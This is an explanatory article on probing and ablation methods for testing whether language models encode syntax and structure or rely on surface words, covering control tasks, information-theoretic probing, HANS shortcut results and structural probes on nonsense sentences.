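# Probing and ablation tests of whether language models represent linguistic structure or rely on surface words

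## What does it mean to represent structure rather than words?

A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict text. When a model names the author of an unsigned essay, or picks the grammatical sentence out of a pair, it may do so because it encodes how the parts of the text fit together, or because it relies on a few words that indicate the answer. Researchers use two main methods to find out which. Probing tests whether a property can be detected in the numbers that the network computes as it processes the text. Ablation removes something from the text or the network and measures what the model then gets wrong. The difference matters in practice because a probe meant to flag dangerous requests may miss one in fresh wording if it responds only to a handful of words.

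### From text to activations

Software first splits a text into tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and looks up a fixed list of numbers for each. The network then recomputes each token's list at a series of layers, mixing in information from other tokens, so that the numbers for "bank" differ between a sentence about rivers and one about loans. The list for one token at one layer is an activation, also called the model's internal representation of that token. The model predicts the next token from the activations at the last layer.

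Activations deep inside a language model can still carry a good deal of information about the words themselves. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier at each layer to identify the token that an activation came from. Its accuracy was very high in the earliest layers, lowest around the middle of the network, somewhat higher after that, and lower again near the end. They also compared each of a set of sentences with a paraphrase and with a distractor that reused most of its words but changed the meaning. At every depth, some distractors were closer to the original than the paraphrase was, though this happened less often in later layers. It happened even in models tuned to measure similarity of meaning, when the distractor changed only an attribute or a relation.

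The classifier in that experiment is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the text from a model's activations while the model's weights stay frozen. In the notation of *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a model turns a text $x$ into activations $f_l(x)$ at layer $l$, and the probe maps $f_l(x)$ to a property $z$, such as a part of speech or an author's name. Text ablation removes or scrambles part of the input and measures the loss of accuracy. Internal ablation leaves the input unchanged and removes part of the activations while the model runs. The part removed can be a single neuron (one number in the activations), a direction (a weighted combination of those numbers) or a subspace made up of several directions.

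### Words and arrangement

A lexical cue is information carried by which words occur, regardless of their order or grammatical role. A structural cue is information carried by how the text is arranged, such as its word order, syntax, punctuation patterns or layout. "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors" contain the same words but differ in who visited whom. A bag-of-words baseline, a classifier whose only input is word counts, must therefore give the same answer for both sentences.

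The reverse test keeps the structure fixed and changes the nouns and verbs. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) compares "The cat that the dog chased meowed" with "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail". Both sentences nest one clause inside another, but anyone who knows that dogs chase cats can guess who did the chasing in the first without parsing it. No such knowledge helps with the second. The benchmark has 360 sentences of this kind, with up to six levels of nesting. DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all released between late 2024 and mid-2025, answered questions about plausible and implausible sentences about equally well at one or two levels. From three levels on, they did better on the plausible ones, and at six the average gap exceeded nine percentage points. The most likely explanation is that the models relied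 on word associations when they lost track of the structure. On questions about the consequences of an action, however, plausibility lowered the scores.

The cat and the waiter sentences still share "the" and "that". These are function words, like "of" and "she", whose role is mainly grammatical. Content words (nouns, main verbs, adjectives and adverbs) mostly carry the subject matter. Function words make it hard to separate words from structure neatly, because their counts are a lexical cue that carries structural information. A text with many instances of "which", for example, probably has many relative clauses. Deleting the function words from a text also removes much of the evidence for its syntax.

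### Why style is a hard case

Style is how something is written, as opposed to what it is about. Linguists do not equate style with structure, or subject matter with words. In *A Survey on Representing Linguistic Style*, Wegmann, Aggazzotti and colleagues define a linguistic style as the distinctive patterns of language use of a person, a group, a type of text or whatever else is being studied. These include patterns of vocabulary, syntax, word formation, spelling and discourse. They may correlate with meaning but should not chiefly measure it. By this definition, preferring "commence" to "begin" is as much a matter of style as preferring long sentences. A model that recognises a novelist by vocabulary alone has used lexical cues, but it may still have recognised style. The arrangement of a text can also reveal its subject matter. A recipe's layout, for example, strongly suggests that the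 text is about food.

Function words can also vary with subject matter. *Authorship Identification Under Domain Shift* (Wang, 2026) cites a corpus of Greek newspaper articles by two authors in which four of ten frequent function words varied significantly with topic. Wang also distinguishes writing style, the formal choices visible in one text, from authorial style, the choices a writer repeats across texts. Some of those choices belong to the register, the variety of language that suits a situation. Wang reports an argument by the linguist Jack Grieve, who compared two opinion columnists of similar background at the same newspaper and found that they differed mainly because each wrote in a slightly different register. If Grieve is right about authors generally, a classifier that tells them apart may be detecting how each approaches a kind of writing task rather than a fixed personal grammar.

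A classifier can tell writers apart using only counts of common words, and the Federalist Papers are the classic example. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published these 85 essays in 1787 and 1788 to support the new U.S. Constitution, all under the name "Publius". Scholars long disputed whether Hamilton or Madison had written some of them. In 1963 the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace compared how often the two men used function words, which are small, common words such as "upon". Hamilton used "upon" often and Madison hardly ever did, and the counts of this and similar words pointed to Madison as the writer of the disputed essays. Function words were useful because both men were arguing for the same constitution, so the subject matter did little to distinguish them.

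Hamilton's use of "upon" is part of his style by the survey's definition, since it is a distinctive pattern in his word choice, but it describes almost nothing of that style. You could not learn how he built a sentence or paced an argument from how often he used the word, and changing every "upon" to "on" would remove the cue while leaving the prose nearly the same. Wang therefore asks for separate evidence that a method identifies authors, that it measures stylistic similarity, and that it still works when the topic or genre changes.

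### Shortcuts and the HANS test

Mosteller and Wallace wanted to know who wrote the essays, and the word "upon" was good evidence of that. The same kind of cue becomes a problem when it is a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the right label in the data at hand but is not the property the test is meant to measure.

The best-known demonstration comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). In 2019 systems scored well on MNLI, a collection of several hundred thousand such pairs written by crowd workers. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that the systems were relying on three rules of thumb:

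- Lexical overlap: a sentence entails anything built from its own words. The rule wrongly accepts "The doctor paid the actor" after "The doctor was paid by the actor".
- Subsequence: a sentence entails any unbroken run of its words, as with "The actor danced" after "The doctor near the actor danced".
- Constituent: a sentence entails any complete phrase or clause in its parse tree, as with "The artist slept" after "If the artist slept, the actor ran".

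Training on MNLI encouraged the systems to adopt the rules. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that supported the overlap rule and 261 that contradicted it. About half of those 261 had a negation in the premise, which a model could treat as a special case. Unlike the overlap rule, the other two rules depend on how words are arranged, so a shortcut need not be lexical.

McCoy and colleagues' test set, HANS, has 30,000 pairs generated from templates. Every hypothesis reuses words of its premise, but in half the pairs it does not follow from the premise. They trained four systems on MNLI, including BERT, which was then among the strongest language models. All four were nearly perfect on the pairs where the hypothesis follows, but on the others they mostly scored below 10%, where guessing would give 50%. BERT was wrong every time the subject and object were swapped. People also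 found HANS harder than MNLI, but crowd workers were about equally accurate whether the hypothesis followed (75%) or not (77%), so their errors did not come from the three rules. Adding 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data removed nearly all the failures, except in a system with no access to word order, which kept failing wherever order mattered.

Later models did better, though unevenly. The table gives accuracy on the pairs where the hypothesis does not follow. The BERT scores come from a rerun in *UNMASK* (2026). *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested the other two models without giving them any examples.

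| Model | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 9.5% | 1.4% | 5.3% |
| Llama 2 13B (chat) | 42.2% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 73.5% | 80.0% |

The low scores in the Llama row could come from a general preference for answering "entailment" rather than from the overlap rule. Every HANS pair shares its words, so either would produce the same scores. BERT's 84% on MNLI, a three-way choice, rules out such a preference for BERT, but Llama 2 13B scored only 54% on a balanced sample of MNLI, which is too low to rule it out.

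*When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) reports that GPT-4o scored 82% on HANS as a whole, compared with 52% for the paper's own BERT. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama 3.1 and Mistral models did poorly on HANS with no examples in the prompt and much better with even one. The team also trained two more models and found almost no HANS items in their training text, so leaked answers are unlikely to explain those models' results. But training on MNLI still produces the old pattern in newer models. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on just 1,000 MNLI pairs. Both models scored about 92% on MNLI, but they scored 39% and 45% on the HANS pairs where the hypothesis does not follow.

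### Predictable, decodable, used

Suppose a language model attributes a disputed Federalist essay to Madison. Three claims about how it does so are easy to confuse: that the author can be predicted from the text, that the author can be decoded from the model's activations, and that the model uses that information from its activations to make the attribution.

Whether a property can be predicted from a text depends on the text, and can be tested without a language model. Mosteller and Wallace, for example, used word counts to infer who wrote the disputed Federalist papers. A bag-of-words baseline measures how well lexical cues alone predict a property, and text ablation measures how well it can still be predicted after some of those cues are removed. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) deleted every noun from MNLI pairs and found that systems that answer directly,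 without reasoning first, kept 36–72% of their above-chance accuracy. They attribute this to shortcuts in the dataset. Even without nouns, the sentences evidently contain enough information to predict many of the labels.

A property is decodable when a probe can predict it from the activations. The model computes its activations $f_l(x)$ from the text $x$, so they cannot hold more information about the author $z$ than the text does: $I(z; f_l(x)) \le I(z; x)$, where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. But the model can make that information easier for a small classifier to extract. A probe's accuracy therefore means little without comparison to a word-count baseline. If counting "upon" separates Hamilton from Madison equally well, the probe's accuracy may show only that the activations preserve "upon". A probe can also memorise its training examples,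 so researchers check for this with control tasks that use random labels.

Recovering a linguistic property with a probe does not show that the model uses it. Belinkov describes experiments in which researchers trained models on data where a linguistic property never varied, so it could not help with the task, yet probes still recovered it. Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, compared probe results with behaviour on sentences such as "John promised Mary to leave", where the person leaving is John although Mary is the nearer noun. Qwen3-14B chose the right paraphrase 58% of the time, while a probe on its activations identified the right person every time. The probe's score is optimistic because it is the best result across many layers and token combinations, on only two dozen sentences of this type. Still, BERT's failure on HANS fits the same pattern. It scored zero when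 the subject and object were swapped, although other work had found it good at making verbs agree with their subjects, which requires telling a subject from an object.

Behavioural tests such as HANS, and text ablation on a trained model, show which features of the input the model uses to answer, but not which activations carry that information. Researchers test this with internal ablation, for instance by erasing the direction that a probe reads. If the model can no longer tell Hamilton from Madison but otherwise works as before, it was relying on that direction. If nothing changes, the model may never have used the direction, or it may have the same information elsewhere.

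## What does a probe's accuracy show?

### Running a probing experiment

Assistants built on language models often have tools such as web search or a calendar, and the model must work out what a request needs before it can pick one. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) used a typical probing procedure to test whether models encode these needs. They labelled requests on three yes-or-no questions: whether the answer depends on outside information, whether it takes processing such as arithmetic or comparison, and whether carrying out the request changes anything, as booking a flight does.

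A model computes an activation for every token at every layer, so researchers must choose which to read. Choo and colleagues used those of the prompt's last token. In the models they studied, an activation depends only on its own token and earlier ones, so one near the start cannot reflect the whole request. They ran each request through the model once, before it wrote any reply, and saved the last token's activation at every layer without changing the model's weights.

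For each question and layer they then fitted a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation and converts it into a probability. Write $a_i$ for the activation of request $i$, and let $y_i$ be $1$ if the answer to the question is yes and $-1$ if it is no. Training looks for the weights $w$ and constant $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \log\left(1 + \exp\left(-y_i(w^\top a_i + b)\right)\right) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

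Each term in the sum is close to zero when the weighted sum is far on the correct side of zero, and grows as the weighted sum moves toward the wrong side. The last term penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to fit the quirks of individual examples.

Choo and colleagues trained probes on 1,600 requests, used 160 others to choose the best layer for each question, and tested on 920 new ones. The separate set of 160 matters because whichever of the 32 layers scores best on one set of requests does so partly by luck. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probes used layers 14, 7 and 16 and answered all three questions correctly for 94.0% of the test requests, compared with 12.5% expected from guessing.

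### Why high accuracy is weak evidence

The 94.0% shows that the labels are decodable. It does not show what the probe relied on, and there are several uninteresting possibilities.

An accurate probe may have learned the task during its own training. Activations preserve most of the text, so a large probe with enough training data could learn to parse sentences from them, much as it could from the raw words. Its accuracy would then reflect the probe's ability to parse rather than the model's. A probe may also memorise the part of speech of each word. Most English words nearly always have the same one, so a probe that can identify a word can usually tag it correctly from memory.

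A probe may be accurate because it reads a property that correlates with the label. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) describes probes that predict language learners' proficiency from their writing. On new texts from the collections used in training, the probes beat a baseline by 0.141 on a scale of agreement with human grades where 1 is perfect. On texts from other collections, the lead shrank to 0.043. The paper attributes the drop to the probes having learned properties that correlated with the grades in the training collections, such as topic or language.

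Small differences in accuracy can also be noise. In *DIRECTPROBE*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) repeatedly trained the same classifier to label the meanings of prepositions, and its accuracy varied by up to about 8% between runs.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. They assign each distinct word a random tag and use that tag for every occurrence of the word. If "cat" is assigned "adverb", for example, every "cat" in the data is labelled an adverb. Grammatical knowledge doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe can do well only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

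Two hypothetical probes for parts of speech can have similar accuracy but very different selectivity. Probe A scores 95% on the real tags and 60% on the random ones, so its selectivity is 35 points. Probe B scores 96% and 93%, so its selectivity is 3 points. Because B can memorise almost any list of words and tags, its 96% accuracy is little evidence about the activations. A is much worse at memorising, so a good deal of its 95% accuracy must come from regularities that many words share.

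Hewitt and Liang found nearly this contrast in ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, while a small neural network with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Cutting the hidden units to ten raised the network's selectivity, the gap between the two scores, from 4.5 to 16.6 points and lowered its accuracy on real tags by only 0.1 points. The linear probe was less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). It may have been more accurate on the first layer only because words are easier to identify there.

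However, a selective probe can miss information. On the harder task of finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the neural network was more accurate than the simpler probe (92.3% against 89.0%), although its selectivity was slightly negative. Some of ELMo's information about syntax was evidently not in a form that the simpler probe could extract.

High selectivity makes it unlikely that a probe memorised a tag for each word, but the regularities it found may still be lexical. A word embedding, the fixed list of numbers that a model looks up for each word, can place nouns near other nouns without any information about the sentence. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore claims too much when it treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the property. Low selectivity can also mislead. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe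 that other tests suggested was selective scored 74.5% on random tags. The paper questions the assumption that success on a control task must come from the probe alone, because activations encode which word they belong to.

Control tasks are also hard to extend beyond single words, as Belinkov points out. A word can keep the same random tag each time it occurs, but an essay usually occurs only once. Some researchers shuffle the labels among the examples instead. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), this lowered probe accuracy on a three-way task from 69–91% to about 33%, which is chance. But shuffling breaks the link between the labels and everything in the text, so a probe that relied entirely on one telltale word would also fall to chance.

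Random labels are more informative when they are tied to the shortcut that one suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying succeeds more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore gives all activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels only among activations at the same position. For Llama 3.1 8B, the real probes beat the shuffled control by an average of 0.284 in AUROC (the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one), a gap that position alone cannot explain.

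### Testing on unseen words

Researchers can also check for memorisation by testing the probe on words that were not in its training data. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) explains why this is difficult. A word's activation depends on its sentence, so researchers have to divide the data by sentence, and any two large sets of sentences share most of their frequent words. The words that appear only in the test set are mostly rare, so they are a poor comparison for the rest.

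The paper solves this by splitting the training sentences at random and training the probe on one half. It then compares the probe's accuracy on test words that occur only in that half (seen words) with its accuracy on test words that occur only in the other half (unseen words), so both groups are about equally rare. The model in the experiment translated Czech into English. With 30,000 training sentences, a linear probe on the model's word embeddings tagged 93.5% of the seen words correctly and 88.0% of the unseen ones. On the activations that the model computed from whole sentences, the probe tagged 95.8% of the seen words and 95.9% of the unseen ones correctly, so memorising gave it no measurable advantage. With only 50 training sentences, the gap on the word embeddings was 24 percentage points. The method cannot test words like "the", which occur in both halves of any split.

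### The information-theoretic objection

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected to the whole enterprise. Researchers often describe probing as measuring how much information a model's activations hold about a property. Taken literally, this is the mutual information $I(z; f_l(x))$ between a property $z$ and the activations, which cannot exceed what the text $x$ reveals about $z$. It is not lower either, as long as no two texts produce exactly the same activations, which is almost certain when each activation has hundreds of finely graded numbers. Anyone could then, in principle, work back from the activations to the text. So

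$$I(z; f_l(x)) = I(z; x)$$

whatever the model has learned. By this measure an untrained network does as well as a trained one.

Pimentel and colleagues concluded that there is no real difference between a probe that learns the task and one that finds structure in the activations. They therefore recommended using the most accurate probe that researchers can train, and argued that a perfect probe would reveal facts about language rather than about the model. They also saw no reason to prefer probes that are bad at memorising, since memorising words is part of knowing a language.

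Instead of using control tasks, one study compared probes trained on the activations of a multilingual version of BERT with probes trained on fastText, which gives each word the same embedding in every context. The two kinds of control are equivalent if both are random, according to *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020). In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. It fell to 0.39 bits given the fastText embedding and to 0.23 given BERT's activation, so context removed only 0.16 bits more. BERT gave more information than fastText about parts of speech in just five of eleven languages. It gave more information about the grammatical relation between a word and the word it depends on in all eleven, but the difference was at most 12% of the original uncertainty. High accuracy on parts of speech is therefore poor evidence that a model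 represents sentence structure, because the words alone provide most of the information needed to predict them.

In the other six languages, BERT did slightly worse than fastText on parts of speech. In theory BERT cannot do worse, since its activations also identify the word. Pimentel and colleagues blamed the limited training data. The result shows that real probes measure what a particular classifier can extract from a limited number of examples, rather than mutual information. Pimentel and colleagues urged researchers to find a rigorous measure of how easy that extraction is.

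### Measuring ease of extraction

In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) answer the objection with the example of an encrypted document, which holds the same information about its topic as the original but is much less useful to someone without the key. In their view, a model does useful work when it makes a property easier to read, even though it adds no information.

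Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure ease by the length of a message. Suppose that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends a small first block uncompressed. Both of them train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next one. The better the predictions, the fewer bits she needs. They retrain on everything sent so far and carry on until Bob has all the labels. The total length is

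$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_i(\text{block } i+1)$$

where $K$ is the number of possible labels, $t_1$ is the size of the first block, $S$ is the number of blocks, and $p_i$ is the probability that the probe trained on the first $i$ blocks gives to the correct labels in the next one. If a probe needs many examples to learn a property, the message is long, even if the probe is accurate in the end.

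Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a large probe. On ELMo's word embeddings, it scored 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on the random ones, so the meaningless task looked easier by accuracy. Message length ranked the tasks correctly, at 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones. Accuracy ranked the tasks incorrectly for eight of the ten probe designs they tried, and message length for none. On the first layer that takes in context, the real tags needed 96 kilobits and the random ones 515.

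However, a short message does not show that the probe relied on structure. If a single word reveals the label, a probe can learn the connection from a few examples, and the message will be very short.

Hewitt and colleagues tackle that problem more directly by asking what the activations add to the word. The usual approach is to score a probe on the activations and subtract the score of a probe on the word embeddings. To see how that can go wrong, imagine activations that encoded part of speech only for ambiguous words like "love". Few words are ambiguous, so the embeddings would win easily, although the activations held just the information that depends on context. Conditional probing gives the embedding $B$ to both probes:

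$$\text{Perf}([B; f_l(x)]) - \text{Perf}([B; 0])$$

Conditional probing compares two probes, one given the embedding and the activation, and the other given the embedding and a row of zeros. In ELMo, the usual method of subtracting the embedding's score from the layer's gives 0.20 bits of information about part of speech for the first contextual layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing gives 0.22 and 0.20, so much of the apparent decline came from losing information about the word itself. In RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, information about part of speech that the embedding lacks also lasted into deeper layers than earlier work had suggested.

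This method removes the contribution of the word itself, but not that of its neighbours. If "the" comes just before "love", "love" is probably a noun. A trace of the previous word in the activation would therefore raise the probe's accuracy, even if the activation encoded no grammar.

### Baselines from the text and from untrained networks

For a property of a whole text, the obvious comparison is a bag-of-words baseline. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) uses the same kind of classifier for this baseline as for its probes. Like many such baselines, this one uses TF-IDF, which gives rare words more weight than common ones.

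Baselines of this kind can be hard to beat. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), one reached an AUROC of 0.90–0.98 at detecting toxic language and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026), a baseline using only word counts sorted questions into six levels of difficulty with 73% accuracy, where chance is 16.7%. A probe that scored 80% on the same questions would be about 63 percentage points above chance but only 7 above the baseline.

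A probe can clearly outperform a bag-of-words baseline without detecting linguistic structure. Activations encode which words are similar, so a probe that has learned to respond to "buy" will probably respond to "purchase" too, even if "purchase" was missing from the training texts. A bag-of-words baseline can't use words it wasn't trained on, so the probe may score higher only because it can use more words.

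*Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (Jeong, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) uses several controls to test probes that distinguish eight kinds of step in a model's written solutions to mathematical problems, such as recalling a formula or doing arithmetic. For Qwen3-8B, predicting the kind of step from its position alone gave an AUROC of 0.718, compared with 0.849 from its words and 0.937 from the model's activations. The probe still scored 0.919 on steps that contained vocabulary typical of a different kind of step. This is better evidence that the probe doesn't just rely on typical words than its higher score over the word baseline, because a probe that did so should have done badly on those steps.

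Testing a probe on an untrained network can also show how much of its accuracy comes from the input and the architecture rather than from what the model learned. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's word embeddings but ran them through a network with random weights. A linear probe on the result tagged parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, against 96.6% for the second layer of the real ELMo. The words are still easy to identify after passing through the random network, and knowing the word is nearly enough to tag its part of speech. Probes for finding the word that each word depends on reached 79.9% accuracy on the random network and 89.7% on ELMo's first layer. Training clearly helped on this task, but the comparison does not show whether ELMo had learned grammar or just which words tend to go together.

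### When the wording misleads

Choo and colleagues compared their 94.0% with three text-only baselines. The first, a bag of words, also counts pairs of adjacent words, so it captures a little word order. The second adds short sequences of characters, and the third uses E5, a separate model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning. They then tested every method on 220 new requests whose wording suggests a wrong answer to one of the three questions. In one, a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables, and the request is for the number of cables listed. The title suggests that live inventory must be checked, but the answer is in the request. The table shows how often each method answered all three questions correctly.

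| Method | Main test | Misleading wording |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0% | 60.5% |
| Bag of words | 83.3% | 38.6% |
| Words and character sequences | 86.0% | 35.9% |
| E5 sentence embeddings | 84.1% | 37.3% |

The probe's lead over the bag of words doubled, from about 11 points to 22. If the probe had relied only on the cues that the bag of words uses, its accuracy should have fallen just as far. Better handling of synonyms is also unlikely to explain the lead, since E5 has that advantage too and did no better than the bag of words. The activations evidently provide information that these baselines miss, but it need not be grammatical, because what a request needs depends largely on its meaning.

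The probe's lead over the bag of words also varied with the question. On requests that were misleading about whether any processing was needed, the probe answered that question correctly 67% of the time and the bag of words 44%, worse than a coin toss. On whether the request changes anything, the probe scored 97% and the bag of words 79%. But Choo and colleagues defined that label by the explicit verbs in the request, so "book a hotel" counts as a change and "find a hotel" does not. A probe could therefore do well by recognising verbs, provided it could tell when a verb is an instruction and when the same word is part of, say, a title.

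The probe's accuracy fell by 34 points, most likely because some of the cues that helped it on the main test now pointed to the wrong answer. The new requests may also have been harder or less familiar for other reasons, since a language model wrote them to mislead. Neutral requests written in the same way would have helped to separate the two explanations, but the set has none. In either case, 94.0% overstates how reliably the probe detects what a request needs when the wording changes. The accuracy of probes on three other models fell to between 58% and 62%. Choo and colleagues did not test whether the models use the information that the probes detect to choose a tool.

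### Predicting activations from features

All these probes predict a property from activations, which makes it hard to compare properties. In *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026), probes of a speech model identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. The tasks differ in difficulty, so these scores do not show which property shapes the activations more.

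Their solution, the encoding probe, works in the opposite direction and predicts the activations from known features of the input. For BERT, the lexical features are a fastText embedding of each word. The syntactic features include its part of speech, its grammatical relation to other words, its depth in the parse tree, its position and the length of the sentence. A linear regression with a penalty on large weights combines them. Its error is the share of the variation in the activations that it fails to explain,

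$$UV = \frac{SS_{\text{res}}}{SS_{\text{tot}}} = 1 - R^2$$

where $SS_{\text{res}}$ is the sum of the squared errors and $SS_{\text{tot}}$ is the total variation. Shen and colleagues then refit the regression without one set of features. The rise in the error is what that set contributes beyond the others.

Removing either the lexical or the syntactic features from the BERT regression raised the error, though removing the lexical features raised it more. The syntactic features therefore helped predict something in the activations that the word embeddings did not. This is evidence against the view that syntax can be decoded from the activations only because the words predict it.

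The ranking is less secure. The fastText embedding has 100 numbers, and a larger set of features can explain more simply because it is larger. When Shen and colleagues compressed the embedding to 25 numbers in a test on a speech model, its contribution fell to about 57% of the original. Some of the syntactic contribution may also not come from grammar. BERT adds a code for position to every token it reads, so a word's position would help predict its activation even if BERT had learned no syntax. Removing position and sentence length separately from the grammatical labels would show how much of the contribution comes from grammar.

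## Do models encode sentence structure apart from the words that fill it?

### The structural probe

Part-of-speech probes classify words one at a time, so they give little information about how a sentence fits together. Linguists often describe that with a dependency tree, which links each word to its head, the word that it depends on grammatically. In "The dog chased a cat", "The" depends on "dog", "a" depends on "cat", and "dog" and "cat" both depend on "chased". The distance between two words in the tree is the number of links on the path between them:

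| | The | dog | chased | a | cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| **dog** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| **chased** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **a** | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **cat** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In 2019 John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced the structural probe, which tests whether a model's activations reflect these distances. *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) gives a compact account of the method. Let $h_i$ be the activation of word $i$. The probe multiplies it by a matrix $B$, which for the smaller version of BERT typically turns 768 numbers into 64, and treats the result as the word's position in space. The squared distance between two words is then

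$$d_B(i,j)^2 = \lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2$$

Training looks for the matrix that brings these squared distances as close as possible to the tree distances $d_T(i,j)$, by minimising

$$\sum_s \frac{1}{|s|^2} \sum_{i,j} \left| d_T(i,j) - d_B(i,j)^2 \right|$$

where $|s|$ is the number of words in sentence $s$. Dividing by its square stops long sentences, which have many more pairs of words, from dominating. The correct distances come from annotated sentences, and the same $B$ has to serve for all of them.

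Squared distances can fit any tree exactly, because each link can have its own dimension. In the example, "chased" can be at (0,0,0,0), "dog" at (1,0,0,0), "The" at (1,1,0,0), "cat" at (0,0,1,0) and "a" at (0,0,1,1). "The" and "a" differ by 1 in all four dimensions, so their squared distance is 4, which matches the table, as do the distances for the other pairs.

To turn predicted distances into a tree, software links the closest pair of words first, then the next closest, skipping any pair that earlier links already connect. The attachment score is the share of the correct links that appear in the resulting tree. If a probe predicted 0.8 for "chased" and "a", 1.3 for "chased" and "cat", and the right distances for all other pairs, the software would link "chased" to "a" and "a" to "cat", then skip "chased" and "cat" because they were already connected. The tree would contain three of the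 four correct links, for a score of 75%. Linking each word to the next one produces the same tree without using any grammar, so an attachment score needs a baseline, just as a probe's accuracy does.

Simon Chervenak reports in *The Banana-Exporting Casino Imprisoned the Neutron* that Hewitt and Manning's original scores were 79.8% for the smaller version of BERT and 82.5% for the larger one. Hewitt writes in *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* that ELMo and BERT encode human-like parse trees to a surprising extent.

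These trees are simpler than the ones linguists use because their links have no direction or label. "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors" both link "visited" to the same two nouns. A probe could get every link right even if the activations held no information about who visited whom. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, calculate that a five-word sentence has 125 possible trees of the simple kind, and just over a billion when each link has a direction and one of 36 labels.

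### Nonsense words and absurd sentences

A bigger problem is that words linked by grammar are often related in meaning too. Dogs often chase things, so a probe could link "dog" to "chased" from that association alone. To separate grammar from meaning, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell drew on Noam Chomsky's sentence "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical but makes no sense. They took the test sentences from an annotated English collection and replaced many of the content words with invented words of the same grammatical category, such as "povicated" for "enjoyed". They left the function words in place, so each sentence kept its tree. They called the results Jabberwocky sentences, after Lewis Carroll's poem.

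They trained two kinds of probe, the structural probe and the perceptron probe, on normal sentences and tested them on the nonsense. Both use the same formula for distance, but the perceptron probe is trained directly to get the links right. With the perceptron probe, attachment scores for BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points, but all three models still beat the baselines. BERT was 20.4 points ahead of a baseline that had only each word's fixed embedding and its position in the sentence.

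The structural probe did worse. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell scored it by the correlation between predicted and correct distances, and compared it with a baseline that ignores the words and guesses a typical tree for the sentence's length. BERT's lead over this baseline shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly less than the 0.584 from linking each word to the next. So how much structure seems to survive depends heavily on the probe and the measure.

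Both probes evidently relied on something that the invented words lack, which could be grammatical information rather than meaning. A model can learn from ordinary text that "devour" takes an object and "sleep" usually does not, but it has no such information about "povicate". Invented words may also produce activations unlike those the probes were trained on. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell made no claim about how much syntax the models encode, and warned that the fall may reflect a weakness of the probes. A fairer test would also train the probes on nonsense, but the researchers did not have enough invented words to do this.

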